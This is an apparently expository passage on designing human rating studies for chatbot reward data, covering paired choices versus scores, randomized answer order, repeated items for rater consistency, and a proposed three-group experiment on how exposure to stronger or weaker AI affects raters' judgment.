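Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, provide evidence for collecting both choices and absolute scores. Fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, judged 150 paintings on five qualities, both by scoring each painting from 1 to 5 and by comparing paintings in pairs. The rankings from their choices agreed better than those from their scores, at 0.80 against 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Zhao and colleagues report that this advantage remained when they used equal numbers of judgments, so it does not seem to come only from having more comparisons (about 24 per painting for each quality, against one score from each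 expert).

Zhao and colleagues used choices to determine the order of the paintings. Choices alone could not establish what counted as a 3 or a 4, so they fixed the scale using paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. Chatbot developers could similarly ask for a forced choice and a separate acceptability verdict, as Chen and colleagues suggest. They could then compare people who have seen different alternatives without confusing stricter raters with more discerning ones.

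Showing answers in random order takes almost no effort. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three people compared 150 pairs of anonymous answers in random order, while AI judges saw each pair in both orders. Suppose raters pick the better answer 85% of the time when it is on the left and 65% of the time when it is on the right. Random order gives an average of 75%, which is fair to both answers, whereas a developer who always put the new model on the left would overestimate it. Random order does not make any single choice more accurate, so the developer still needs enough comparisons for position effects to average out.

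Repeating items shows how much a rater's judgment varies when the answers stay the same. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two AI answers were, then rate some of the pairs again much later with the answers in reverse order. Each person's ratings were highly stable, but agreement between people was only moderate, at 0.37 for overall similarity, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each person apparently had a consistent idea of similarity that others only partly shared. The study also included pairs of identical answers to catch inattentive raters.

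Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. Repeating 5% adds $250 to a project of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each. They recommend at least 15–20 repeats per person, but that is enough to catch only very erratic raters. If someone agrees with their earlier choices 68% of the time, the margin of error is about 20 points either way with 20 repeats and about 9 points with 100. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend an "unsure" option, so that people without a preference don't have to invent one.

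A developer can measure the effect of worked examples or references before using them on a whole project, with a rating task that combines a forced choice, acceptability verdicts, random order and some repeated items. Half the raters could see the examples and the other half could start without them.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

Chen and colleagues propose randomly assigning people to use stronger or weaker AI to see whether this changes their verdicts on the same saved answers. To test whether exposure improves the data, researchers would also need pairs of answers with known flaws and a way to measure the effect on a model trained on the data.

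The experiment could have three groups of 100 people. For two weeks, one group would use a strong model for a set of everyday tasks and another would use a weak one, through identical websites that hide the model's name. The third group would do the same tasks without AI. Comparing only the first two groups could mislead, because weak models make more mistakes and might give people more practice at finding them. If so, the weak-model group could become better judges than the strong-model group, even if exposure improved both.

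Everyone would then judge 30 saved pairs of answers in random order. In some pairs, one answer would be sound and the other a copy with one planted error. In others, the two answers would have the same content but different styles, or one would be more accurate and the other better written. Participants would choose the better answer, say whether each one was acceptable, and mark any errors. A few pairs would appear twice to measure how often participants judge the same pair differently.

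Half the pairs should cover subjects that did not come up during the two weeks. Someone who used a strong model to fix a tap may notice that an answer leaves out a valve because they have learned about plumbing. Better judgment about an unfamiliar subject would be stronger evidence that exposure had taught them how to assess AI answers.

| Difference from the group without AI | Most likely explanation |
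|---|---|
| Accepts fewer sound and flawed answers, but marks no more errors and chooses equally well | A higher standard |
| Marks more planted errors and chooses the sound answer more often | Better discrimination |
| Marks the same errors, but chooses differently between accuracy and style | Different weights |

With 3,000 choices per group, the researchers could detect a rise in correct choices from 76% to about 80% if they used all the pairs and allowed for some similarity among each person's choices. Only some pairs would contain a planted error, so they would need more participants to detect a rise that small on those pairs alone.

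The researchers would next train a separate reward model on each group's choices, using the same pairs, number of labels and training method. This would require many more pairs than the 30 that everyone judges. They could test the reward models on new answers with known flaws, then use each model to train a copy of the same chatbot. New users would each try one copy on practical tasks, without seeing the alternatives. If users of the chatbot trained on the strong-model group's choices made fewer mistakes, deliberate exposure would have passed the whole test.

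A follow-up a month later would show whether the effect lasts. If people had returned to their old standards but still caught more errors, a developer could train raters once and correct their thresholds later. If they had also stopped catching the errors, raters would need fresh examples before each project.
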